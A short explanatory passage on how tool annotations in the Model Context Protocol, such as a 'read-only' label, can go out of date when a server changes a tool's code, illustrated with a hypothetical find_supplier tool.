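Labels can also become outdated. When an MCP server changes its tools, it should notify clients that have asked for updates. Since July, servers have also specified how long clients can keep a saved copy of the tool list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. These features help a client keep its list current, but a developer can change the code behind a tool without changing its label. If an update to find_supplier made it save each search to the supplier's record, the wholesaler's client could download a fresh list every five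 minutes and still receive the old "read-only" label.
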